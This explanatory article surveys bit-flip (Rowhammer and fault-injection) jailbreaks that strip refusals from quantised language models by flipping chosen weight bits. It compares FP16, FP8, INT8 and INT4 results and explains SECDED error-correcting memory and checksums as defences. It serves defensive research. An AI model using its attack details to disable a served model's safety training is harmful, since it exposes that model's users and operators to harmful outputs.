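# Error-correcting memory and checksums as defences against bit-flip jailbreaks of quantised language models

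## What is a bit-flip jailbreak, and where could a defence catch it?

A bit-flip jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model stop refusing harmful requests by changing a few of the model's bits in a computer's memory. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, without anyone writing to it. The attacker doesn't have to alter the prompt, because the changed model answers plain harmful requests that it would have refused before. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the attack on language models in *PRISONBREAK*, and needed between 5 and 25 flips per model.

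Computers have long had protection against accidental bit flips, such as those caused by a cosmic particle striking a memory chip. Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits beside the data and compares them with the data on each read. The common form, SECDED, corrects any one wrong bit in a block and detects any two. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) works later, during computation. It checks a matrix multiplication by comparing sums taken before and after it, which should match. Engineers designed both for random faults, so they may not stop an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

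### Weights in memory

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying them with numbers that represent the text. Training sets the weights. A server then copies them from disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), where they stay while the service runs. According to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the weights of Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, take up 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format, and those of the 70-billion-weight version take up 140 GB.

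The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor reads the weights from memory again for each token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) estimates that a 70-billion-weight model reads 140 GB of weights per token and moves less than 1.4 GB of other data. A flipped bit in the weights therefore enters the computation for every token, for every user of the service, until someone reloads the model. The file on disk stays intact, so comparing it with the publisher's copy won't reveal the flip, but a check that runs whenever the processor reads a weight has a new chance to catch the error with every token.

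Refusals are stored in the same weights as the rest of what the model has learned, not in a separate part of this memory. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then adjust the same weights by training it on examples and feedback to decline harmful requests. To find which weights produce refusals, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used 30 harmful requests that the first model refused and the second answered. After receiving the safety-trained model's feed-forward weights (the matrices that hold most of a model's numbers), the second model refused 27 of the 30. Copying the attention weights instead produced only 10 refusals. In another pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights had less effect, producing 17 refusals out of 30. The transplant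 that produced 27 refusals also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, so the same matrices contributed to both proper and mistaken refusals.

A model can nevertheless stop refusing harmful requests while keeping most of its other abilities. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified about 3% of the weights in two Llama 2 chat models as critical to safety but to little else. Removing these weights raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, from 0 to over 90% and left general ability largely intact. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still 210 million, so this finding does not explain how two dozen bits could be enough. Part of the explanation is that flipping a single bit can change a number by a large amount.

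### What one flip does to a weight

The 16-bit format, FP16, stores a number in binary scientific notation, with one sign bit, five exponent bits that set the order of magnitude, and ten mantissa bits that set the digits. Coalson and colleagues give the example of a weight of −0.1094, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Flipping a mantissa bit can change it to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117, which hardly matters, but flipping an exponent bit can change it to −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) also reports fault-injection experiments in which particular exponent bits accounted for most of the severe damage in FP16.

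Reading 140 GB for every token is slow and takes a lot of energy, so operators shrink the weights. This is quantisation: the software divides a weight by a scale, rounds the result to a small whole number, and stores that number as a code. To use the weight, it multiplies back:

weight ≈ scale × code

An INT8 code has eight bits and is in two's complement, the usual way of writing negative whole numbers in binary. The top bit counts for −128 and the lower seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so codes run from −128 to 127. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which all the weights that feed one output of a layer share a scale.

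Suppose the weights lie between −0.01 and +0.01, as most do according to *any4* (2025), a proposal for a 4-bit number format. The scale is then about 0.00008, and a weight of 0.0004 gets the code 5, or 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit changes the code to 4 and moves the weight by one step of 0.00008. Flipping the top bit, the sign bit, subtracts 128 from the code, which gives −123 (10000101) rather than −5, and the weight becomes −0.0097. This is a large change for the weight, but the new value is still within the range of the other weights, and no single flip of an INT8 code can push it beyond that range.

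INT4 works the same way with codes from −8 to 7, so flipping the sign bit moves the code by 8. For the same weights, each step is larger (the scale is about 0.0014), so this flip shifts the weight by roughly 0.011, about as much as in INT8. Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by 1/15 of the whole range, compared with 1/255 in INT8. Many 4-bit schemes instead use codes from 0 to 15 and subtract an offset, the zero point, before scaling. Flipping the top bit in these schemes also moves the code by 8.

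FP8 sits between the two families. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defined two versions and recommended E4M3 for weights. E4M3 has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. The other version, E5M2, reaches 57,344 and is used for gradients in training. Flipping the top exponent bit of an E4M3 value multiplies or divides it by 256, compared with 65,536 in FP16. FP8 weights also have a scale, which software commonly sets so that the largest weight in a matrix is near 448. With that scale, a flipped weight cannot end up far outside the original range unless the flip produces the bit pattern for "not a number".

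| Format | Bits of one weight | Flip of the lowest bit | Largest change from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | at most 0.1% of the weight | 65,536 times the weight |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 sign, 4 exponent, 3 mantissa | at most 12.5% of the weight | 256 times the weight |
| INT8 | 8-bit code | 1 step in a range of 255 | 128 steps |
| INT4 | 4-bit code | 1 step in a range of 15 | 8 steps |

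*Effect of a single flip on an ordinary stored value. For INT8 and INT4, one step equals the scale.*

These bounds gave researchers reason to expect that quantised models would be harder to jailbreak. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* and found it only partly right.

The bounds also hold only for the codes, not for the scales, which are ordinary floating-point numbers. In the layout that *BitShare* (2026) describes, 128 neighbouring weights share one 16-bit scale, so an error in a scale changes all 128. Quantised models also keep some other small groups of parameters in a wider format, because rounding them would reduce accuracy too much. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) calls these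 high-precision tensors. In language models they include the normalisation weights, which keep the values passing between layers at a steady size. The official compressed files of Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2 store these weights in floating point.

### How bits come to flip

GPUs and ordinary computers hold a model's weights in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). A DRAM cell stores one bit as electrical charge in a capacitor, behind a transistor that works as a gate (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*). The cells form a grid. A wire called the wordline opens all the gates in a row together, and the row's contents move into a buffer that the processor can read. The capacitors leak charge, so the memory has to rewrite every row, typically every 64 milliseconds.

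Rowhammer flips bits in one row of DRAM by accessing nearby rows very often, on the order of tens of thousands of times between two refreshes. Each access switches a row's wordline on and off, which can release trapped electrons into a neighbouring cell's capacitor or, through the wire's electric field, draw electrons out of it. If enough charge moves before the next refresh, the cell reads as its opposite value. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) confirms that real chips show flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, so a defence cannot assume that errors go in only one direction. The research group that described the effect in 2014 found it in more than 80% of the memory modules it tested, from all three major manufacturers, and could cause it with an ordinary program that had no special privileges. In *Retrospective* (2023), Mutlu, a member of that group, wrote that the problem had become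 much worse as cells shrank, and that researchers had found ways around the chips' built-in countermeasures, which refresh a row early once its neighbours have been accessed too often. Olgun and colleagues tested 212 DDR4 chips and found that the number of accesses a row can withstand before a bit flips changes unpredictably over time. A limit set from one measurement therefore lets some flips through, and they conclude that prevention needs to be backed by error correction. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that GPU memory is also vulnerable by demonstrating Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out.

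### Who the attacker is

In the published studies, a company runs a safety-trained model as a service on hardware it shares with other customers, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker can run programs on the same machine with a normal user's rights but cannot read or write the company's memory, and the operating system is not compromised. Coalson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's exact weights, which is realistic because many services run open-weight models that anyone can download. They also assumed that error correction on the GPU was off. Zahran and colleagues used much the same setting for quantised models. The attacker in Abumandour and colleagues' study knows the model's architecture but none of its weights, while Liu and Chen consider one who also knows the defence and how its owner configured it. A defence should be judged against this last attacker, since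 error-correcting codes and checksums are widely documented. Bit-flip attacks matter when someone else runs the model, because anyone who only wants a model without refusals can retrain a private copy of an open one.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Accidents and attacks can flip the same number of bits and have very different results. Liu and Chen corrupted the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small open model, at a bit-error rate of 3 in 10,000, or roughly 200,000 wrong bits. In 500 random trials, most of the damaged copies still predicted text nearly as well as the original, but 26 collapsed. Liu and Chen examined representative collapses and found single bit flips that could reproduce the failure on their own. The harm depended on where a flip landed, and in the cases they traced, the affected weight multiplied a signal far larger than those around it.

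Abumandour and colleagues measured the same unevenness in ResNet18, an image classifier. One random flip in its quantised weights reduced accuracy by a median of 0 percentage points, compared with 75 for one in its high-precision tensors. In the image classifiers they tested, the INT8 weights made up as much as 99.8% of all parameter bits, so random flips nearly always landed where they did no harm. An attacker can choose which bits to flip, so a low failure rate under random flips, which is what reliability tests usually report, is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The attacker's choice is limited, however, because only some cells in a given chip will flip.

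Most early work on chosen bit flips aimed to ruin a model. Zahran and colleagues describe an attack on a ResNet-18 classifier in which 13 flips reduced accuracy to near guessing. An operator would probably notice that quickly. A jailbroken model has to keep working, and Coalson and colleagues selected flips that preserved the quality of ordinary answers so that the change would go undetected for as long as possible. Routine quality checks would miss such a change. Unless a separate filter checks what the model writes, a defence has to detect the change in the bits or the arithmetic.

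Attack success rates can count a model that the bit flips merely damaged as jailbroken. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without typical refusal phrases as a success, and a model reduced to gibberish would pass that test. In preliminary trials, Coalson and colleagues saw models that agreed to a request and then repeated one word endlessly, or agreed and then refused. A success rate is most informative when the study also shows that the answers make sense and that the model keeps its other abilities.

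### Two places to check

A defence could check a weight at two points between memory and the model's output. The first is when the processor reads a block of bits from memory. Error-correcting memory compares the block with its check bits before passing it on. The data then travels through the chip's caches to the arithmetic units, where software typically turns the codes back into weights and multiplies them with the activations, the intermediate values that the model has computed from the prompt. The second point is after that multiplication, when ABFT checks the result.

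Error-correcting memory and ABFT cover different faults. Huang and colleagues distinguish memory faults, which corrupt a weight before the processor uses it, from computation faults, which corrupt a result just after the processor produces it. Error-correcting memory addresses only memory faults. It treats all bits alike, whether they belong to a code, a scale or a normalisation weight, and whether a flip would move a number by one step or by 128. ABFT was designed for computation faults, and it can detect a changed weight only if its checksums come from the unchanged weights. It also covers only matrix multiplications. Normalisation weights usually multiply values one at a time, so ABFT does not cover them, although Abumandour and colleagues found that single flips did the most damage in these weights.

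## How few flips does it take to jailbreak a quantised model?

In simulations, 25 chosen flips jailbreak some INT4 models about as thoroughly as they do 16-bit models. INT8 models usually take more flips and FP8 models take more still. One FP8 model still refused after 150 flips. Most of these figures come from one study by Zahran and colleagues, which followed up Coalson and colleagues' attack on 16-bit models.

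### The 16-bit baseline

Coalson and colleagues attacked ten open chat models in FP16, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They sent each model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. Before the attack, the models gave harmful answers to 9% of the requests on average. After 5 to 25 simulated bit flips, the rate was between 80% and 98%. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by an average of 2.3 points from about 62%. The largest loss, 5.6 points, was on school mathematics problems.

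The early flips raised the success rate the most. In Llama 2 7B, the first ten raised it from 1% to 63%, and another fifteen brought it to 87%. Larger models were no harder to jailbreak. Llama 3 took 18 flips with 70 billion weights and 20 with 8 billion. The type of safety training made a small difference. The three Vicuna models had only been fine-tuned on example answers, and they took 5 to 20 flips. The other models had further training on human preferences and took 13 to 25.

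An attacker can jailbreak a model without having its exact weights if a closely related model is public. Flips chosen on an earlier version of Tulu 3, from before its last stage of safety training, had a 70% success rate on the finished model. Flips transferred between two versions of Vicuna built on different base models had a success rate of only 20%.

Coalson and colleagues then repeated the attack on real hardware with five of the models. Using Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction off, they flipped 19 to 25 bits per model and reached success rates of 69% to 91%. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. Only ten cells in the memory they examined would flip, and two of those were enough for the whole attack.

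The one quantised model tested, an INT8 version of Vicuna 7B, was harder to jailbreak than the floating-point versions. Its success rate reached 36.5%, 24.5 points above the unattacked model, while versions in three floating-point formats reached 89% to 93%. The researchers noted that more flips might raise the INT8 figure and left the question to later work.

### Four number formats compared

Zahran and colleagues compared FP16, FP8 (E4M3), INT8 and INT4 versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They quantised only the weights. They simulated up to 150 flips in software, one at a time, and repeated the HarmBench test as the flips accumulated.

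| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 13.2 / 86.8 / 84.9 | 4.4 / 79.2 / 93.1 | 5.7 / 91.8 / 86.8 |
| FP8 | 14.5 / 13.2 / 57.2 | 3.8 / 3.1 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 17.0 / 66.7 |
| INT8 | 17.6 / 51.6 / 86.2 | 5.0 / 25.8 / 74.2 | 5.7 / 32.1 / 79.9 |
| INT4 | 16.4 / 84.3 / 84.9 | 6.3 / 41.5 / 84.9 | 8.2 / 80.5 / 81.1 |

*Attack success rate in per cent after 0 / 25 / 150 simulated flips, according to HarmBench's classifier (Zahran and colleagues).*

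INT4 offered little protection. At 25 flips, the attack success rates for two of the three INT4 models were within about 11 points of those for their FP16 versions. Phi-4-mini took fewer flips to jailbreak in INT4 than in FP16, and after ten flips the success rate was 78% in INT4 and 38% in FP16. INT8 slowed the attack, but by 150 flips all three INT8 models answered most of the harmful requests.

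FP8 models resisted the attack best. At 25 flips, no FP8 model's rate had risen more than 12 points from its starting value, and at 150 the FP8 version of Llama 3 8B gave fewer harmful answers than before the attack. The paper's abstract reports rates below 50% for INT8 at 25 flips and below 65% for FP8 at 150, but the table shows one model above each limit.

The first few flips sometimes made a model look safer. In the INT8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, the jailbreak success rate fell from 17.6% to 3.1% after five flips, then rose to 84.3% after 75. An operator who sampled the model's answers early in such an attack would not have noticed a problem.

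These counts have two weaknesses as a measure of the danger. Zahran and colleagues flipped bits only in the codes, so an attacker who can also reach the scales might need fewer flips. They also did not report testing the models' ordinary abilities after the attack, so some of the models may have become noticeably worse at everything else. Coalson and colleagues checked for this in their own models and largely ruled it out.

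### How much the judge matters

Zahran and colleagues also scored the answers with two other automated judges, Llama Guard 3 and WalledGuard-C, and the three judges often disagreed. On the FP8 version of Llama 3 8B with no bits flipped, HarmBench's classifier flagged 3.8% of the answers as harmful, Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.1%, and WalledGuard-C flagged 59.7%. The judges' rates were closer on most of the attacked models, where Llama Guard 3 was up to 17 percentage points above HarmBench's classifier.

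The researchers also counted how many flips it took for the success rate to reach 70% according to any of the three judges. FP16 models took 9 to 13 flips, INT4 models 7 to 14, and INT8 models 32 to 56. Among the FP8 models, only Phi-4-mini reached 70%, after 147 flips. This measure favours the attacker because it uses the highest of the three judges' success rates. Llama 3 8B in INT4 passed the threshold at 13 flips because WalledGuard-C flagged 73% of the answers, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 35%.

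Searching the answers for refusal phrases, a common shortcut, can be even less accurate. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes a prompt-based attack, with no bit flips, on an INT4 version of Qwen3-4B. The phrase search counted 80% of the answers as compliant, while a language model trained to judge such answers counted 46%.

The attack's settings added further noise. When Zahran and colleagues changed the sample requests used to choose flips in FP16, the peak success rate varied by 8 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B and by 20 in Phi-4-mini. Small differences between formats therefore mean little. But the gap between INT4 and FP8 at 25 flips was 38 to 71 points, depending on the model, which is too large for this noise to explain.

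### Why fewer bits per weight do not mean more safety

INT4 leaves the attacker the fewest bits to choose from, but moving from INT8 to INT4 mostly removes bits whose flips have little effect. Flipping one of the top four bits of an INT8 code moves the weight by about 50%, 25%, 13% or 6% of its range, while flipping one of the four bits of an INT4 code moves it by about 53%, 27%, 13% or 7%. The remaining four INT8 bits each move the weight by about 3% or less. Switching to INT4 therefore barely hinders an attacker who can choose which bits to flip, and it makes a random flip more likely to change a weight substantially.

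This explains why INT4 is no safer than INT8, but not why it did worse. Coarser rounding may have already weakened the refusals. According to *Jagged Robustness*, Qwen3-4B complied with 44.1% of harmful test requests in INT4 and 35.9% in a 16-bit format, without any attack. But in the models that Zahran and colleagues tested, the INT4 versions started at most 3.2 points above the FP16 versions, so any such weakening barely showed before the flips began.

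FP8 has as many bits as INT8 but resisted much better, so the way the bits encode a number matters as well as how many there are. In INT8 or INT4, one flip can shift the weight of 0.0004 from the earlier example by about 0.01. In FP8 with the usual scale, one flip can increase it at most sixteenfold, a shift of 0.006. This smaller shift is consistent with FP8's better resistance, but the difference seems too small to explain on its own why Llama 3 8B resisted completely.

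Limiting the size of each change makes a jailbreak harder but doesn't prevent it. Coalson and colleagues tested a defence for FP16 models that forced every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer, much as a quantised format does by design. Across three models, the defence cut the average success rate from 87% to 10%. When they then chose only flips that stayed within the range, the rate rose to 70%.

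A failed attack is also only weak evidence that a format is safe. Zahran and colleagues tried a second version of their attack on Llama 3 8B in FP8 that could rewrite a whole weight at each step instead of one bit, but the success rate stayed around 6%. Either this model is robust in FP8, or the method is bad at choosing changes in that format. In the two other models, the attack reached a higher success rate when it had more sample requests to work from. The FP8 success rates after 150 flips are therefore not an upper limit on what an attack could achieve.

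Quantising a model after the flips doesn't reliably undo the jailbreak. Zahran and colleagues jailbroke two FP16 models with 150 flips and then quantised them. The attack's success rate on Llama 3.2 3B fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 83.6% in FP8 and 84.3% in INT8. On Phi-4-mini it stayed at 86.8% in FP8 and rose to 89.3% in INT8. Conversion to INT4 lowered the rates to 39.6% for Llama and 62.3% for Phi, but both remained far above those of unattacked INT4 models.

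Both defences can miss flips made before the conversion, because error-correcting memory computes its check bits, and a checksum of the converted weights is calculated, from weights that are already wrong.

### Ruining a quantised model

In several studies, ruining a quantised model took fewer flips than jailbreaking one. These attacks show which parts of a quantised model are most fragile.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, attacked INT8 versions of seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and measured the damage on a general knowledge test and a sentiment classification test. In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, one flip in the INT8 weights was enough to push accuracy below chance, and the other three took three to seven flips. When they also allowed flips in the high-precision tensors, one flip was enough in all 14. Each result is the best of three runs.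 Every flip kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would have missed it.

The high-precision tensors also gave the attacker more options. For Qwen3-1.7B on the knowledge test, Guo and colleagues found two flips in the INT8 weights, either of which could ruin the model by itself. When they included the high-precision tensors, they found 62 such flips.

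Abumandour and colleagues needed less precision still, as they flipped random bits within the high-precision tensors of four language models with 8-bit weights. On each model, at least 81.5% of the runs fell to chance accuracy within 64 flips, and the median successful run took at most 24. When they spread 64 random flips over all the parameters, at most 12.5% of the runs fell to chance. Nearly all the fragility that the experiment exposed is therefore in the high-precision tensors, which hold less than 0.04% of these models' parameter bits. Storing the weights in fewer bits did not help, as 96% of the runs on 6-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B succeeded.

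Well-chosen flips in the quantised weights can be just as destructive. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced four INT4 models to near-chance accuracy with 1, 3, 12 and 24 flips, without knowing the exact weights. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports that 50 flips cut the accuracy of an INT8 model with 32 billion weights to below 10%.

Models differ widely in how easily bit flips damage them. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested the top 64 bits chosen by each of five published methods, flipping one bit at a time in INT8 weights. With the most damaging method for Mistral 7B, 62 of the 64 flips at least halved the model's accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, no method found more than three such flips. The number of flips needed to ruin or jailbreak one model is therefore a poor guide to the number needed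 for another.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports jailbreaking Qwen and DeepSeek models by flipping a single bit in their weight files. In one group, 91.2% of the samples reportedly bypassed the safety training, but average accuracy was 5%, compared with 57% after random flips, which looks more like general damage to the models than a jailbreak. The paper's formal description also assumes 16 bits per weight, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to quantised weights.

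A defence that guards only the small high-precision tensors would block the easiest way to ruin a model, but probably not the easiest way to jailbreak one. In preliminary trials on FP16 models, Coalson and colleagues found that their method never picked a normalisation weight, and they left these weights out of the attack. Zahran and colleagues jailbroke quantised models by flipping bits in the ordinary codes, which fill almost all of the memory.

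### Simulated flips and real ones

All the quantised jailbreaks above are simulations that let the attacker flip any bit. The results of Guo and colleagues, Almalky and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues are also simulated in this way.

Abumandour and colleagues carried out their attack on a server with DDR4 memory, using Rowhammer from a program without special privileges. The median accuracy of all four language models fell to 25%, which is chance level on a four-option test. About 125 to 130 flips landed in the high-precision tensors each time, at least five times the median in their simulations. This is evidence that Rowhammer can ruin a quantised language model on real memory, but it does not show that an attacker could place the more selective flips that a jailbreak requires.

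The nearest thing to a hardware jailbreak of quantised models came in November 2026 and used a different kind of fault. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) had physical access to small NVIDIA computers of the kind used in robots, and disturbed their memory with electromagnetic pulses. A single pulse while an FP8 model was loading could corrupt the scale shared by a whole matrix, which cancelled that matrix's contribution until the next reload. In the attack's best case on Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell from 98 to between 23 and 35 out of 100 harmful requests, and the model lost about one point on a general knowledge test. Gemma 3 1B went from 93 refusals to 47 with no loss on that test.

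The attacked models refused less often, but their answers were not always harmful. An AI judge considered 32 to 38 of the attacked Llama model's answers unsafe, and many of the rest were vague, off-topic or garbled. It considered 50 of the attacked Gemma model's answers unsafe. A second AI judge counted somewhat more refusals for both models.

Horvath and colleagues also aimed pulses at models while they were answering. For 97% of requests to an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, at least one of 50 attempts produced an unsafe answer. The figure for a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 1B was 53%. These rates cannot be compared with those of Zahran and colleagues, whose flips stayed in place for every request.

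The experiment also doesn't show how many chosen flips a jailbreak takes. The devices encrypt their memory, so disturbing even one stored bit turns at least 16 bytes into random values when the processor decrypts them. In separate simulations, Horvath and colleagues found that damage to a scale reduced refusals but such random damage to quantised weights did not, so an attacker who targets the weights has to choose which bits to flip.

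Their work supports using simulation for part of the question. In 11 of 12 hardware faults on Gemma, the damaged model and a software simulation of the same damage gave identical answers to at least 98 of 100 requests. Software can therefore predict how the model will behave once the changed weights are known. Whether an attacker can make those changes on a particular chip is a separate question, and the only direct comparison for jailbreaks comes from the 16-bit results. For the five models that Coalson and colleagues attacked on the A6000, the average success rate was 89% when any bit could flip and 78% on the real card. None of these studies includes the same test for a quantised model.

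## What does SECDED memory guarantee?

SECDED memory repairs any one flipped bit in a codeword and reports any two. A codeword is a block of data bits together with its check bits, typically 64 data bits (enough for eight INT8 weights) and 8 check bits in server memory. If three or more bits in the same codeword flip, the memory may change yet another bit and log a successful repair. The guarantee applies to each codeword separately, and a large model fills hundreds of millions of them.

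### Parity and distance

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The data 1011 has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1 and the memory stores 10111. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. If two bits flip, the number of 1s is still even, so the check passes.

Hamming (1950) reports in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* that two relay computers built by Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1940s had 8,900 relays between them and suffered two or three relay failures a day. Their self-checking circuits detected the failures, but computations running unattended overnight often stopped as a result, so Hamming wanted a code that could correct errors as well as detect them.

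The Hamming distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so flipping one bit of a word produces a word at distance one from it. A code uses only some of the possible words as codewords, and its minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two different codewords.

| Minimum distance | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | detects one flip |
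| 3 | corrects one flip |
| 4 | corrects one flip and detects two |

SECDED codes have a minimum distance of 4. After one flip, the word is one bit away from the original codeword and at least three bits away from any other, so the decoder changes it to the nearest one. After two flips, the word is at least two bits away from every codeword, and the decoder reports an error because no single codeword is the best choice. After three flips, the word may be one bit away from a wrong codeword, in which case the decoder changes it to that codeword.

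### One codeword, step by step

Hamming's eight-position code, now known as the extended Hamming (8,4) code, stores four data bits in eight. Data goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each of the following groups must contain an even number of 1s:

| Check | Positions |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Overall | 1 to 8 |

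For example, the data 1011 represents −5 in INT4. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 receive 1, 0, 1 and 1. Checks A and C each cover two 1s in the data, so positions 1 and 4 receive 0. Check B covers three, so position 2 receives 1. The first seven positions now hold four 1s, an even number, so position 8 receives 0 and the codeword is 01100110.

When the processor reads the codeword, the decoder repeats the checks and writes 0 for each pass and 1 for each failure, in the order C, B, A. These three digits are the syndrome, which Hamming called the checking number. If one bit in positions 1 to 7 has flipped, the syndrome is that bit's position in binary.

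If only position 6 flips, the memory holds 01100010. Checks C and B fail and A passes, so the syndrome is 110, which is 6 in binary. The overall check also fails, as it does after any odd number of flips. The decoder flips position 6 back.

If the bits at positions 3 and 6 both flip, the memory holds 01000010. The syndrome is 101, or 5, but the overall check passes, which cannot happen after a single flip. Flips at positions 1 and 4, 2 and 7, or 5 and 8 would give the same result, so the decoder cannot determine which pair to repair and reports a detected uncorrectable error.

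If three bits flip, at positions 3, 6 and 7, the memory holds 01000000. The syndrome is 010, or 2, and the overall check fails, as if only position 2 had flipped. The decoder flips position 2 and produces 00000000, the valid codeword for the data 0000. The weight's code has changed from −5 to 0, and the memory has logged a routine correction.

Changing the wrong bit in this way is called miscorrection. It causes silent data corruption, because the processor uses the wrong value without an error being reported. In this small code, any three flips cause a miscorrection, because whenever the overall check fails, the syndrome matches one of the eight positions. Some sets of four flips go undetected. For example, flipping all four 1s in 01100110 gives 00000000, which passes every check.

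The same procedure can be written with a matrix H, which has one row per check and a 1 wherever that check covers a bit. Every codeword c satisfies Hc = 0, where sums count only as even (0) or odd (1). If e marks the flipped positions, the memory returns c + e, and the syndrome is

H(c + e) = Hc + He = He

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cerberus* that the syndrome depends only on the error pattern. The decoder therefore responds to a given set of flips in the same way whatever weights the codeword holds.

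### The code in server memory

Four check bits for every four data bits would double the memory a model needs. Longer codewords are more economical, because each additional check doubles the number of positions that a syndrome can identify. For single-error correction with m data bits and k check bits, Hamming's condition is

2ᵏ ≥ m + k + 1

The syndrome needs a different value for each bit position and one more for "no error". For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, because they give 2⁷ = 128 values and the 71 positions plus "no error" need only 72. An eighth check bit, for the overall check, gives the (72,64) code. Kim and colleagues report that the standard DDR4 server module carries 8 check bits with every 64 data bits, and that most processors use them for SECDED.

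Many memory systems use a version of this code that Hsiao, an engineer at IBM, published in 1970. It has no separate overall check. A related patent, *Optimum Apparatus And Method For Check Bit Generation And Error Detection* (Hsiao and Kolankowsky, filed in 1969), assigns each data bit to an odd number of checks, using the smallest available odd numbers first. In a (72,64) code, 56 data bits belong to three checks each and the other eight belong to five. A single flip therefore makes an odd number of checks fail. The decoder can distinguish this from two flips because they make an even number fail, as Reviriego, Pontarelli and Maestro (2013) explain in *Optimised decoding of odd-weight single error correction double error detection codes*.

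Three flips make an odd number of checks fail, as a single flip does. Eight checks can fail in 128 odd combinations, and 72 of these are the combinations that single flips produce. If three flips produced all 128 equally often, the decoder would miscorrect 72/128, or 56.25%, of triple errors. In *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, Thunig, Borchert and colleagues (2024) simulated every possible triple in a (72,64) Hsiao code and found that the decoder miscorrected 56.45% and reported the other 43.55% as uncorrectable.

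| Flips in one codeword | Repaired | Miscorrected | Reported as uncorrectable | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 56.45% | 43.55% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 99.18% | 0.82% |
| 5 | 0% | 56.23% | 43.77% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 99.22% | 0.78% |

*Outcomes over all possible combinations of flips in a (72,64) Hsiao codeword. The first two rows are the code's guarantee, and the others are simulation results from Thunig and colleagues.*

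These shares hold only if the decoder recognises a syndrome that matches no bit. Buch (2023) warns in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* that this takes extra logic, which a simple textbook design might lack. Buch, who works for the memory manufacturer Micron, also calculated that the same eight check bits would detect any three flips and about 99.6% of larger errors if the decoder never tried to repair anything, compared with 71.48% of multi-bit errors when it also corrects. However, a decoder that only detects errors would leave every accidental single flip unrepaired.

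Some SECDED codes miscorrect fewer triple flips than others. Richter, Oberlaender and Goessel (2008), in *New Linear SEC-DED Codes with Reduced Triple Bit Error Miscorrection Probability*, found a lower limit on the share of triple flips that Hsiao-type codes miscorrect, then constructed other SECDED codes that miscorrect significantly fewer. But no SECDED code with a minimum distance of exactly 4 can reduce the share to zero, because at least two of its codewords differ in only four bits. If any three of those bits flip in one codeword, the result is one bit away from the other, and the decoder will correct it to the wrong codeword. Stronger codes, such as BCH codes, can correct several flips but need more check bits.

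The exact layout on GPUs is less certain. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analysis suggesting that NVIDIA workstation cards store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, and assumes this means one check byte for each 16 data bytes. By Hamming's condition, eight check bits can provide full SECDED for at most 120 data bits, but 16 bytes contain 128. So the cards must either use a different layout, such as one codeword for all 32 bytes, or fall slightly short of the full guarantee.

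### Flips per codeword and flips per model

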